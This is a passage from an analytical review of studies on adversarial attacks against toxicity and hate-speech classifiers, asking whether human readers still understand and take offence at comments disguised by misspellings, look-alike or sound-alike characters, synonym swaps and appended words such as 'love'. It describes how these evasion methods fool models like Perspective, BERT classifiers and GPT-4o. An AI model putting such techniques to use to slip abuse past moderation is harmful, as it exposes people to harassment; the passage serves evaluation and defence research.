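The two studies appear to disagree about replacing letters with variants of the same letter. Seth and colleagues found that text altered by Eger and colleagues' method was very hard to read at high strengths, but Eger and colleagues' readers had recovered nearly all the characters from such text. Both findings can be true. Eger and colleagues measured what people could eventually write down, while Seth and colleagues relied on their own impression of how hard the text was to read, and a reader who puzzles over a sentence may recover words that look unreadable at first glance.

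A bigger problem with treating the annotators' judgements as a test of recovery is that they never had to say what word they saw, so "legible" means only that they thought they could read it. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters to reduce the risk of mistaking "ban" for a good version of "man". They also removed swear words and slurs, so the data provide little direct evidence about the words that matter most in abusive comments.

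The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because, they argue, context can only make a word easier to read. That is reasonable for a word that readers can't quite make out alone, but less safe for one that looks like another word, since the wrong word may also fit the sentence.

### From "dumb" to "dub"

The mild insult "dumb" shows how this can happen. The likely readings below are illustrations, not experimental results.

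| Altered version | Change | Likely reading in "You're so …" |
|---|---|---|
| dummmb | Two letters added | "dumb" |
| dmub | Two letters swapped | "dumb", perhaps after a second look |
| dum | One letter removed | "dumb", because it sounds the same |
| d\*mb | One letter hidden | "dumb" |
| d\*\*b | Two letters hidden | "dumb" or "drab" |
| d\*\*\* | Three letters hidden | "dumb", "dull", "deep" or "dear" |
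| dub | One letter removed | "dumb" with a typing error, or a puzzle |

The word becomes ambiguous when two letters are missing, and when three are missing, readers can't tell whether the remark is hostile. Someone who expects an insult will probably see one, but possibly more because they expect it than because of the text.

Like "dum", "dub" drops one letter from "dumb", but it is a different kind of failure because it is a real word. In "You're so dub", the grammar is wrong, and most people would probably guess "dumb". The same change turns "The dumb version is better" into "The dub version is better", a sensible opinion about a dubbed film, and readers would have no reason to look for an insult. A limit of one changed character accepts both "dum" and "dub".

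### Sound-alikes in Chinese

Much of the research concerns alphabets, where readers can often work out a word from its remaining letters. In Chinese, many characters share a pronunciation, so writers can disguise a word by replacing its characters with others that sound alike. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, about half of them offensive, and made one set with sound-alike characters and another with emoji. To understand the first set, readers have to recognize the original word from its sound. Some of the emoji require an extra step, because readers must name the picture before they can think of a word that sounds like it.

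Xiao and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in each Chinese sentence. They write that higher proportions made sentences difficult to understand and lower ones changed too little, but they don't report testing this on readers. Replacing 30% of Chinese characters also isn't comparable to replacing 30% of English letters, because a Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable.

To examine comprehension more closely, the researchers gave several randomly selected offensive sentences to two students who were proficient in Chinese and active on Chinese social media. The students judged whether each sentence was offensive and explained what it meant. In the six published examples, the students understood the meaning even where the model GPT-4o did not. One sentence combined emoji with the English word "house", which replaced two Chinese characters that sound similar. GPT-4o found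 nothing harmful in it, but the students recognised a wish that certain people would die badly.

This shows that some readers can decode some very indirect spellings. The paper gives no recognition rate, so it doesn't show how often they can, and two regular users of Chinese social media are probably better at this than most people. The explanations were still a good idea, because a toxicity rating alone would not reveal whether a reader had misunderstood the sentence. GPT-4o correctly called another altered sentence offensive but misunderstood what it said, and a human reader could do the same.

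### Readers unlike those in the studies

Eger and colleagues' six readers were native or near-native English speakers, so their results may not apply to people still learning English. Even among Pelli and Tillman's 11 readers, sentence context added between 50 and 140 words a minute to reading speed, and the researchers suggest that this variation may reflect how much people have read. Second-language readers often know fewer words and can predict less from the rest of the sentence, so they will probably recover fewer altered words. How many fewer must depend on the alteration. A digit in place of a similar-looking letter should cause little trouble to anyone used to the alphabet, but a learner who has only seen "dumb" in writing may pronounce the "b" and not recognise "dum".

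Screen readers, programs that read text aloud, work from character codes rather than what the characters look like. A sighted person may see an "o" where the code is for a zero or for a letter from another alphabet. Depending on its settings, the program may announce the character by name, skip it or mispronounce the word. Look-alike spellings, which sighted readers handle well, could therefore make an insult unintelligible to a listener. Sound-alike spellings should still be clear, since "dum" would probably sound exactly like "dumb".

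## How readable text can lose its offence

Readers can understand every word of an altered comment and still find nothing offensive in it. Attacks that replace or add words seldom make a comment hard to read, but they can easily remove or weaken the insult. Even respelling a swear word might soften it for readers who know which word the writer meant.

### Why programs replace insults with compliments

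Zhu and colleagues print three altered comments. The one with "knucklehead" is still insulting, but the one with "capable geeks" is not. They also reject the third, a comment about Facebook in which "sophomoric idiots" who post examples of their "stupidity" became "sophomoric organisations" that post examples of their "achievements". "Sophomoric" is still a criticism, but the altered comment reads as more muddled than insulting.

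No person would offer "achievements" as a synonym for "stupidity", but a program can choose it because of how it looks for replacements. Some of Zhu and colleagues' attacks used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The program treats the 5, 20 or 50 words whose numbers are closest to the insult's as possible substitutes.

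Synonyms and opposites both appear in similar contexts. People describe managers and governments as either "incompetent" or "capable". GloVe's vectors therefore reflect a word's topic much more reliably than whether the writer approves.

Other attacks used BERT, a language model that learned to fill in missing words. BERT proposes words that fit the rest of the sentence, so it could replace an insult about the people running Seattle with praise. WordNet, a database in which people have grouped English words by meaning, is a safer source of replacements because it doesn't rely on context. But a program that takes a word in the wrong sense could still replace the insult "dummy" with "mannequin", and even true synonyms can differ in harshness.

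Requiring the replacement to be the same part of speech doesn't help, since "capable" and "incompetent" are both adjectives. Similarity scores calculated from word vectors like GloVe's have the same weakness.

The attack worsens the problem by using the toxicity score to choose among candidate replacements. Suppose the candidates for "idiots" are "morons", "fools", "people" and "geeks". A good classifier still flags the comment with "morons" or "fools", so the program moves on to "people" or "geeks". A poor classifier might miss "fools", which would be a genuine success because the comment is still insulting. If so, a larger share of the successes against better classifiers should be comments that are no longer toxic, and success rates against those classifiers need more checking by human readers.

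### Do disguised swear words offend less?

A disguised swear word keeps its meaning, so if it offends less, the cause must be its form or why readers think it was disguised. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011) tested whether people react less strongly to a euphemism than to the swear word it stands for.

Twenty-four volunteers with an average age of 21 read eight items aloud from a screen. Two were the swear words that the researchers considered the most offensive in English, and two were the neutral words "glue" and "drum". The other four were stand-ins for these words, such as "F-word" and, for "drum", "D-word". The researchers told participants what each stand-in meant. Each item appeared three times, and after reading it participants said whether it referred to a swear word. They made no mistakes, so misunderstanding the stand-ins does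 not explain any difference in their reactions.

Electrodes on two fingers measured the skin's electrical resistance, which changes with emotional arousal. Between three and six seconds after an item appeared, the response was largest for the plain swear words, smaller for their stand-ins, and much smaller still for the neutral words and their stand-ins. Responses to the swear words and their stand-ins differed significantly (t = 2.25, p < 0.05). Responses to the neutral words and their stand-ins did not (t < 1), which suggests that using a stand-in does not dampen the response to every word.

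Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce think people learn to react directly to the sound or spelling of a swear word, as well as to its meaning. They cite an earlier experiment in which Turkish speakers reacted more strongly to taboo words in Turkish than in English, although they knew the words in both. Another possible explanation is that people who say "F-word" show that they don't want to offend. The researchers can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole difference, because participants were only reading out what the experiment required.

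The result may not apply to respelt insults. Saying a swear word to an experimenter can be embarrassing in a way that reading one on a screen is not. "F-word" also keeps only the first letter of the original word, while most respellings keep nearly all of its letters. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce remark that people react much less to a swear word when its letters are rearranged in the name of a British clothing brand, but they offer no data.

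Marketing researchers have tested a masked swear word more directly. Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022), in *The Power of Profanity*, showed 435 people a review of a portable battery. The title said that it had charged the reviewer's phone "damn fast", "d@mn fast" or "darn fast", and each participant saw one version. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Rating | damn | d@mn | darn |
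|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reviewer's feelings | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
| Participant's own arousal | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.73 |
| Charging speed | 5.98 | 5.66 | 5.73 |

Only the ratings of charging speed differed significantly. Lafreniere and colleagues had expected "d@mn" to make the reviewer's feelings seem weaker, and they concluded that a word that comes close to breaking a taboo is enough to convey strong feelings. But "damn" is a mild swear word, and the reviewer used it to praise a battery. None of the three ratings measures offence, so the experiment supports only a cautious guess that a masked insult would seem about as heartfelt as a plain one.

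Masked swearing is also fairly common in ordinary writing. In 100,000 Yelp reviews, Lafreniere and colleagues found plain swear words in 7,331 and masked ones in 889. Readers have probably seen an asterisk or a stray symbol in a rude word before.

In research published in 2016 by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, people said they often knew which word a bleep or a substitute stood for. The effect was then similar to hearing the word itself, especially with repetition.

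The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) reached a similar conclusion about a marketing firm that sent valentine cards with a partly asterisked swear word to 1,000 addresses. Two people complained, according to Out-Law's *Asterisks don't mask profanities in marketing, warns ASA*, and the firm replied that asterisks were a widely accepted way to avoid causing offence. The ASA said that "the intended meaning was still clear" and that the card was likely to seriously offend some recipients (Lowering the Bar, *Asterisks Don’t Make Expletives Okay*, 2010). More recently, it banned a cancer charity's poster that masked a single letter of a swear word (Bowler, *When is it OK to swear in an ad?*, 2024).

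The setting matters too. DLA Piper (2025) describes an advertisement on a newspaper's website in which the word "facts" almost completely covered a swear word. The ASA thought many people would still understand it, but took into account that the newspaper printed the word fairly often.

These rulings are judgements about what is likely to offend, and two complaints from 1,000 addresses are weak evidence of how many recipients minded. The rulings are consistent with Ofcom's research, though, which found that people who recognise a masked word can still object to it.

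Perhaps masking a swear word makes it somewhat less shocking but leaves the rest of the message intact. Someone who reads "You're a d@mn fool" may flinch less than if "damn" were spelled normally, but the writer has still called them a fool. In most abusive comments, the insult probably matters more than the swear word. Masking could make a bigger difference when the swear word is the only rude part of a comment, as in "I'm so damn tired", but few people would find that toxic even unmasked.

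Readers may also take less offence at a disguised word such as "id*ot" if they think the writer added the asterisk to be polite rather than to get past a filter. People often change swear words to be polite, and *The sound of swearing* found that they tend to choose gentler sounds when they do. Its sample of softened swear words contained 29 approximants (soft consonants such as "l" and "w"), compared with 12 in the originals.

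### Arousal and offence

Skin responses can't show whether a comment is toxic, because swear words arouse people even when they insult nobody. *Swearing as a Response to Pain* cites several experiments in which swearing raised people's heart rate or skin conductance. In some, people repeated a swear word to help them bear the pain of ice water.

People also distinguish taboo from insult when they rate single words. Roest, Visser and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Dutch taboo norms*, asked 87 psychology students to rate 672 Dutch words, of which 202 were taboo. Words rated as both taboo and insulting tended to get high ratings for arousal too, but many words about sex were taboo without being insulting. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study by several laboratories, found that unpleasantness and arousal both helped predict how taboo or offensive people considered a word. Arousal is therefore some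 evidence of offence, but it could also come from embarrassment, amusement or surprise.

A weak skin response doesn't prove that a comment is harmless. A moderator who has read hundreds of insults that day may feel very little at the next one and still correctly remove it. A coldly polite insult also contains no taboo word to react to. Skin responses can help explain why a disguised word has less impact, but researchers have to ask readers whether a comment is still toxic.

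### Friendly words around an insult

Adding words poses a different problem because it leaves the original insult intact. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested several attacks on seven hate speech classifiers, including adding harmless words to the end of hateful text. Their best-known attack removed the spaces between words and added only the word "love".

*All You Need Is "Love"* tested the "love" attack on the nine phrases that Hosseini and colleagues had used against Perspective in 2017. A year later, Perspective scored their misspelt versions higher than it had in 2017, between 0.38 and 0.94, though some still scored well below the originals. The "love" attack lowered the scores of all nine phrases from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. At the time, Perspective described scores below 0.40 as "unlikely to be considered toxic".

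Gröndahl and colleagues argue that adding hateful words to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, but that a hateful comment may stay hateful when ordinary words are added. A classifier that weighs the good words against the bad will therefore make mistakes. The argument is good and suitably cautious about the effect of adding ordinary words, but it assumes that readers can tell where the original comment ends and the added words begin.

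That assumption is easier to accept for one extra word than for many. In some attacks, Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 random words. In one of their Twitter datasets, the median text was 18 words long, so 30 extra words would make up more than 60% of the result. Readers might notice the insult and ignore the rest, or they might take the whole text for spam and not feel addressed.

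Added words that make sense can weaken an insult more than random ones. "You're an idiot, love" could be affectionate or patronising, depending on who says it to whom. "You're an idiot, and I'm so glad I married you" is probably a joke. "My boss told me 'you're an idiot' and I cried all evening" contains the same three words, but the writer is reporting an insult they received. An attack that only checks that the original words are still present would count all of these as preserving the insult.

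The question researchers ask also affects whether readers judge the insult or the whole message. Zhu and colleagues told annotators to answer "yes" if a text "contains toxic material", so a comment that opens with an insult counts as toxic however much friendly text follows. Jigsaw's definition concerns the comment as a whole, so a friendly ending could change the answer.

The rest of a message can also keep it toxic after an insult has gone. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model several labelled examples to teach it to recognise toxic text. One example, labelled "toxic", addresses Democratic voters in the American north-west as "you moons", presumably a damaged version of "morons". "Moons" is not an insult by itself, but the comment goes on to say that Oregon deserves what it gets for being "supid". An attack that ruins one insult in a long rant may leave many others.

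Researchers could test the assumption about added words by showing one group of readers the insult alone, a second group the insult followed by random words, and a third the insult with a friendly sentence. They would ask each group whether the comment as a whole was toxic, and then whom it was aimed at. From the answers, they could tell whether the extra words had diluted the insult, changed its target or merely confused people.

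### Milder, but still "toxic"

An altered text can become milder and keep its label, as the "knucklehead" comment did. Zhu and colleagues also gave the language model the example "Jesus walks blackguard", which is labelled "toxic" too. "Blackguard" is an old-fashioned insult that may puzzle a modern reader more than it hurts them.

The ratings below are invented to illustrate such losses. Ten readers say whether each comment is toxic and rate its severity from 0 to 10.

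| Comment | Readers who call it toxic | Majority label | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He's an imbecile" | 10 of 10 | Toxic | 7 |
| "He's a knucklehead" | 7 of 10 | Toxic | 4 |
| "He's a silly goose" | 3 of 10 | Not toxic | 2 |

Replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" lowers the comment's severity by three points without changing its label. Replacing "knucklehead" with "silly goose" changes the label, although severity falls by only two more points. Even if "knucklehead" gets past the classifier, the attacker has had to post a milder comment than they wanted.

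Some datasets already contain enough information to show such losses. In one collection of Wikipedia comments that Gröndahl and colleagues used, ten people judged whether each comment was a personal attack. Its creators tested models on both the majority verdict and the split of votes. A fall from ten votes for "attack" to six would change the split but not the majority verdict.

Whether softening a text changes its correct label also depends on the categories. A Twitter dataset that Gröndahl and colleagues used separates 1,430 tweets containing hate speech from 19,190 that are merely offensive and 4,163 that are neither. One of the classifiers they attacked was trained on a version that combined the last two groups. If an attack softened a hateful tweet into a merely offensive one, "not hateful" would be the correct label for that classifier, but "harmless" would be an error for a toxicity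 classifier meant to flag both kinds.

Adding up existing ratings of each word's offensiveness might be a simpler way to compare a text before and after an attack. For Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*, 368 people judged how acceptable 186 words were in broadcasts both before and after the evening watershed. In an informal online survey described in CIEP's *The linguistic sophistication of swearing*, 2,788 people rated words from 0 to 10, but their ratings of the same word varied widely.

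But ratings of single words can't show how a word is used in a particular comment. Beers Fägersten, who studied swearing at a university, found that the swearing that people usually rate in such studies differs from the swearing most typical of their conversations. "Damn" has the same rating in "damn fast" and "damn fool", but only "damn fool" insults anybody. Readers therefore need to rate whole comments.

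Raters also need to know whose reaction they are rating. In another experiment, Lafreniere and colleagues asked people whether they found a review offensive and whether most people would. Only some of the reviews contained a strong swear word. On average, participants rated their own offence at 2.20 out of 7 and most people's at 2.78, so they expected others to be more offended than they were.

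## Studies that asked readers to judge altered toxic comments

Several research teams have asked readers to judge altered abusive comments. Some asked whether the comments were toxic, which is the test of validity. Others asked whether the comments kept their meaning, were easy to read, or seemed to be written by a person.

### Labels for original and altered texts

In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and classifiers that detected toxic Wikipedia comments. Their program, TextBugger, looked for the words that most influenced the classifier and either misspelt them slightly or replaced them with words that had similar GloVe embeddings. "Foolish" could become "folish" or "silly".

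The researchers sampled 500 unaltered texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled their target classifier. Mechanical Turk workers labeled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic. Three people were to label each text, and nobody could label more than 20. The study collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers. Readers gave the original label to 95.5% of the unaltered texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. In both groups, nearly all the mismatches came from a few ambiguously worded texts.

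Unlike many other studies, this one has a human baseline and uses altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is very small.

But the figures pool film reviews with toxic comments, and altered reviews are easier to judge. The longer of the two sets of reviews averaged 216 words, and the program changed between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words when attacking commercial services. A reader who has trouble with a few words of a long review can still tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The toxic comments averaged 55 words, and a comment may be toxic because of a single word.

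Pooling reviews with comments could hide a drop in accuracy on comments, and the size of that drop depends on the mix. If each group was half reviews and half comments, and accuracy on reviews didn't change, a pooled drop of 0.6 points means a drop of 1.2 points for comments, which is still small. The drop could be much larger if the altered group contained a larger share of reviews than the unaltered group. Suppose readers correctly label 98% of reviews, altered or not, and 93% of unaltered comments. An even mix of unaltered texts gives 95.5%. If 70% of the altered texts were reviews, an overall figure of 94.9% would mean that readers correctly labelled only about 88% of the altered comments. The paper doesn't give the mix, so a drop this large remains possible.

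The unaltered texts were a random sample, and the paper doesn't say whether they were the originals of the altered ones. If they included clearer cases than those originals, the baseline is slightly too high, which would make the alterations look more damaging than they were. Since the study found hardly any damage, this weakness makes its result a little more convincing.

Participants also marked any words that looked suspicious or inappropriate. They found 30.1% of the errors the program added, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Extra spaces inside words were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their changes are hard to notice.

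The marking task may also have affected the labels. Someone looking for errors reads more closely than someone scrolling through comments, and probably works out more of the misspelt words. If "silly" has replaced "foolish", however, a reader who doesn't suspect a change has no reason to think of the original word, and judges the comment by the milder one.

### Ratings from people who saw only one version

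Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested only toxic comments. Their program misspelt words that it associated with toxicity and repeated harmless phrases from each comment at the comment's end. It sometimes misspelt harmless words too. In one published example, "Whose side" became "Wshoe side" and "professor" became "predessor".

The researchers took 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them labelled toxic in the original dataset. Ten native English speakers each rated the toxicity of 80 comments, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. Each version received two independent ratings, which the researchers averaged.

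The original comment had the higher average rating 14% of the time. The researchers then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired ratings by the direction and relative size of their differences, and found no significant difference at the 1% level. They concluded that their perturbations were unlikely to remove the toxicity for human readers.

Keeping the two versions apart was an improvement, because nobody could use the original to decipher the altered comment. The 14% result is harder to interpret. If it refers to all 200 comments, it amounts to 28 of them, but half of the 200 were not toxic to begin with and had little toxicity to lose. If all 28 came from the toxic half, readers found the original more toxic than the altered version for 28% of the toxic comments.

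The non-toxic comments were still useful because, without them, raters might have noticed that everything was abusive and called every comment toxic. They could also show whether readers mistake any garbled word for a disguised swear word. But both uses require separate results for the toxic and non-toxic halves, and Kurita and colleagues report only the combined figure. They also don't report how often the altered version had the higher average rating, so it is unclear how lopsided the ratings were.

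Each version also received only two ratings. Readers often disagree about unaltered comments, so two pairs of people would sometimes give different averages to the same text. Some of the 14% must come from this disagreement.

The study also did not select altered comments for having fooled a classifier. On the dataset that the 200 comments came from, a BERT-based classifier detected 91.4% of toxic comments before alteration and 59.7% afterwards. The still-toxic share covers only altered comments that the classifier misses. If it misses the most badly damaged comments most often, readers would find fewer of the missed comments toxic than the study's average suggests.

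### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally toxic"

A significance test assumes there is no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. If that would happen often, the result is called "not significant". The data are then compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one.

A study can fail to find a loss of toxicity because it has too few readers. Suppose 20 people read an original comment and 19 call it toxic, while 20 others read the altered version and 16 call it toxic. If the alteration had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. Yet the best estimate from these data is that the alteration lowered the share of readers who find the comment toxic by 15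 percentage points.

A strict significance threshold makes a study more likely to miss a real difference. Kurita and colleagues used 1%, where 5% is more usual. Suppose readers rated the original higher for 28 comments, the altered version higher for 15, and the two equal for the rest. By chance alone, at least 28 of the 43 unequal pairs would favour the original about 3% of the time. This result would be significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. A strict threshold is cautious when researchers want to report an effect, but it also makes a finding of no effect easier to reach.

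Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the smallest loss of toxicity that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out a loss that large. A full equivalence test also checks for an increase, but only a loss matters here, so a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is enough.

The number of judgements needed follows from four choices. Suppose readers call 95% of unaltered toxic comments toxic, and the researchers want to rule out a drop of 5 points. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly ruling it out, and they want an 80% chance of succeeding if the alteration in fact does no harm. The usual approximation for the number of judgements per version is:

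n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 235

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the answers for each version vary by chance. The margin is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of judgements needed.

The calculation also depends on the baseline, because answers vary more when readers are less sure:

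| Readers who call the originals toxic | Judgements per version to rule out a 5-point drop | Judgements per version to rule out a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 235 | 59 |
| 85% | 631 | 158 |
| 75% | 928 | 232 |

These numbers hold only if the alteration has no effect. If it lowers the share from 95% to 94%, ruling out a 5-point drop takes about 400 judgements per version instead of 235, because the true drop is closer to 5 points.

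These figures also hold only if the judgements are independent. Three people who judge the same ambiguous comment tend to make the same mistake, so their answers contain less information than three answers about different comments. With three judgements per comment and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the researchers would need twice as many judgements, or 470 per version. One person's answers to different comments are also correlated, since some people call nearly everything toxic and others hardly anything.

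By this standard, the study by Li and colleagues is stronger than it first appears. Even if each of the 500 texts per version counts as only one judgement, the data rule out a pooled drop of more than about 2.8 points at the one-sided 5% level. It is still unclear whether this result applies to toxic comments or mainly to film reviews.

Kurita and colleagues' sample was probably too small to show the same thing. Their 100 toxic comments had two ratings each, or 200 per version, fewer than the 235 needed even if every rating were independent and the baseline were as high as 95%. Graded ratings can carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but a test for a difference still doesn't establish equality. The finding is compatible with the alterations doing no harm, but it sets no upper limit on the harm they might have done.

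### Whether the meaning survived

Later studies mostly asked readers whether the altered comments kept their meaning. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, argue that replacing offensive words with ordinary synonyms should not work in theory, because the new word would be less offensive and the original meaning would be lost. They tried to avoid this by drawing replacements from word vectors adjusted on deleted tweets that classifiers had not flagged. Those tweets were more likely to include the disguised or unusual wordings that people use.

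One study tested 50 altered tweets on crowd workers and took the majority vote of three people on each question. The first group rated how easy the altered tweets were to read, and the second rated the originals. A third group saw both versions and said whether they meant the same thing.

| Question | Version | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read? | Original | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| Easy to read? | Altered | 35 | 13 | 2 |
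| Same meaning as the original? | Altered | 31 | 17 | 2 |

Only 70% of the altered tweets were easy to read, but only 74% of the originals were, so the 70% figure is not by itself evidence of serious damage. With 50 tweets, though, the comparison is rough. If the two sets of votes are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from an improvement of about 14 points to a loss of about 22.

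Readers judged that 62% of the tweets kept their meaning fully, 34% partly and 4% not at all. (The paper's table prints the last figure as 2%, but 2 of 50 is 4%.) Rusert and colleagues describe this as "only a slight drop in semantic preservation", which seems generous. They had no baseline for this question, such as readers' answers about a harmless spelling correction, so nobody knows how often readers would answer "partly" for almost any change.

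The researchers didn't ask the workers whether the altered tweets were offensive, and their examples show why answers about meaning can't settle whether a tweet is still offensive. In one tweet, "You're a shameless pig" became "You're a self-promotion baboon". The workers judged that the meaning had only partly survived, but the new sentence, though strange, is clearly still an insult. In another tweet, the program changed an accusation of one sex crime to an accusation of a different one, and the workers voted that the meaning was the same. They may have been judging the tweet's general meaning more than its literal content.

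The two tweets that lost their meaning show the opposite problem. In the published one, a rude demand for silence turned into nonsense but kept the words "no one cares". Readers might find it dismissive or merely baffling, and the only way to find out is to ask them whether it is offensive.

### What a 50% gain in meaning preservation means

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier attacks for inventing misspellings by rule, such as TextBugger, which can turn "dumb" into "dub". Their program, ANTHRO, uses spellings collected from text people wrote online. They report that it beats TextBugger by over 50% in preserving meaning and by 40% in stealthiness, meaning how hard the text is to distinguish from human writing.

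To test this, they ran both programs on toxic comments and kept only the comments where both altered versions fooled a BERT-based classifier. Readers saw the original with the two altered versions. In one task they chose the version that better preserved the meaning, and in a separate task they chose the version more likely to have been written by a human. They could also answer "cannot decide".

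There were two groups of readers. The first were experienced Mechanical Turk workers in North America, who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98% and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. The second were professional annotators at a company, who had worked with toxic and hateful text before. These are the average preferences for ANTHRO, where 0.5 would mean no preference:

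| Question | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Better preserves the meaning | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| More likely written by a human | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The claimed gains seem to come from comparing these averages with 0.5. The mean of 0.82 and 0.75 is 0.785, which is 57% higher than 0.5, and the mean of 0.71 and 0.70 is 41% higher. So "over 50%" means that readers preferred ANTHRO's version a little more than three times out of four, not that ANTHRO preserved the meaning of 50% more comments.

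The samples were small. The published statistics for the crowd workers exactly match 40 choices of ANTHRO out of 49 on meaning and 34 out of 48 on human-likeness. For 40 out of 49, the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%. But all four results in the table are significant at the 1% level, and two groups of readers agreed, so the preference is probably real.

Le and colleagues also tested a combined attack that could use spellings from both programs. Crowd workers preferred it to TextBugger alone by 0.64 on meaning and 0.70 on human-likeness. The researchers suggest that a few realistic misspellings are enough to make a sentence look human, while a single bad one can ruin its meaning. If so, a comment can look natural even when readers can no longer recognize its key word.

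Readers said they preferred "stuupid" to "sutpid" because it looked like a genuine typing error, and "gaarbage" to "garage" because they had seen such spellings before. Some relied on what they remembered from Reddit and YouTube, or searched Reddit to see how often people used a spelling. These readers were partly judging how familiar a spelling was, so someone who spends less time on such sites might choose differently.

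None of this contradicts the 94.9% that Li and colleagues found for TextBugger. Readers can prefer one altered comment to another when both are still toxic, or when neither is. A comment can also keep its toxic label after one of its insults becomes "garage", if the rest is abusive enough. The preferences show which program does less damage, but not how many comments from either program are still toxic.

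Two of the same researchers later helped build a dataset of altered comments that people had written themselves. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) argue in *NoisyHate* that program-generated misspellings do not capture all the characteristics of real ones. They had people check the collection, a process described in an earlier version of the paper, *NoisyHate* (2023). Five crowd workers saw each altered text next to its original and rated from 1 to 5 whether one could be substituted for the other. The screening reduced the collection from 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then to 1,339.

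About 37% of the sentences therefore dropped out, even though people had written the spellings in them. The share that had lost their toxicity could be higher or lower, because the workers judged whether a spelling could substitute for the original word. They might have rejected a spelling that was still rude or accepted one that had become milder.

### Recent tests of recognition

Some newer studies check whether readers recover the hidden message. Yang and colleagues used typography, such as bold or highlighted words, to make toxic phrases stand out to human readers. Participants reported whether they had recognised a phrase, and the researchers checked their answers by hand. After this check, recognition averaged 80% and ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the style. That average is lower than the paper's figure for harmful messages, which is over 86%.

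For the easiest styles, mostly highlighted or bold words, 90% to 94% of participants said they had recognised the phrase. When the researchers checked participants' reports, the average recognition rate across all styles fell slightly, but it rose for a few styles, which suggests that some participants had recognised more than they realised. Self-reports are therefore roughly right on average, but a study that relies on them can be wrong about a particular kind of alteration.

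Researchers working on other languages have also begun to include readers. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) includes a test in which people decode altered toxic text. A classifier trained on the study's altered examples misclassified 27% of the texts with changes that kept the pronunciation and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emoji. Readers may well find some alterations harder than others too, though not necessarily the same ones as the classifier, so tests with readers should cover each kind separately.

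*SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a set of tests for Chinese moderation systems, is designed to use alterations that are hard for models but that people can still interpret, because a model's failure to flag unreadable text is weak evidence about how well it moderates.

Most readers who recover a message exactly, including its toxic wording, probably find it harmful. But people taking a recognition test have a reason to decode the message that ordinary readers lack.

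### The studies compared

| Study | What readers judged | Readers and judgements | Question | How versions were shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 500 unaltered and 500 altered texts, including film reviews | 297 crowd workers, 3,177 judgements | Toxic or not; positive or negative | One text at a time | 95.5% of unaltered and 94.9% of altered texts kept their label |
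| Kurita and colleagues | 200 comments, half of them toxic | 10 native speakers, 800 ratings | How toxic? | To different people | Original more toxic 14% of the time; difference not significant at 1% |
| Rusert and colleagues | 50 tweets | 3 crowd workers per question | Easy to read? Same meaning? | Apart for reading, together for meaning | 70% easy to read (originals 74%); 62% same meaning |
| Le and colleagues | Comments altered by two programs | Crowd workers and professionals, about 42 to 51 observations per comparison | Which keeps the meaning? Which looks human? | Together, with the original | ANTHRO preferred by 0.75 to 0.82 on meaning, 0.70 to 0.71 on human-likeness |
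| *NoisyHate* | 2,120 sentences with spellings found online | 5 crowd workers per pair | Can one replace the other? | Together | 1,339 sentences kept |
| Yang and colleagues | Messages with toxic phrases marked by typography | Participants in a recognition task | What does it say? | Altered message to be deciphered | 80% recognised on average after checking |

The percentages in the last column can't be ranked against one another because they come from different questions about different texts. Even for the same comments, the share judged to have the "same meaning" (62%) would probably be lower than the share given the "same label" (94.9%). The exact wording also affects the results, since it is easier to agree that two texts have a "similar meaning" than "the same meaning".

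Only the first two studies in the table asked readers directly about toxicity. Neither published a separate figure for toxic comments, because one mixed them with film reviews and the other with harmless comments.

### Showing versions together or apart

Readers who see the original comment next to the altered version don't have to work out what the altered version means. Someone who sees only "This article is garage" may guess "garbage" or may wonder what the writer meant. If they also see "This article is garbage", they will probably say that the meaning is the same apart from a typing error. Showing both versions is therefore likely to exaggerate how well readers would understand a respelled insult if they saw only the altered text.

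The effect could be reversed when words are replaced. "He's a knucklehead" is an insult on its own, but it looks mild next to "He's an imbecile". A reader asked to compare them may decide that the offence has gone, while the person the comment is aimed at would see only "knucklehead".

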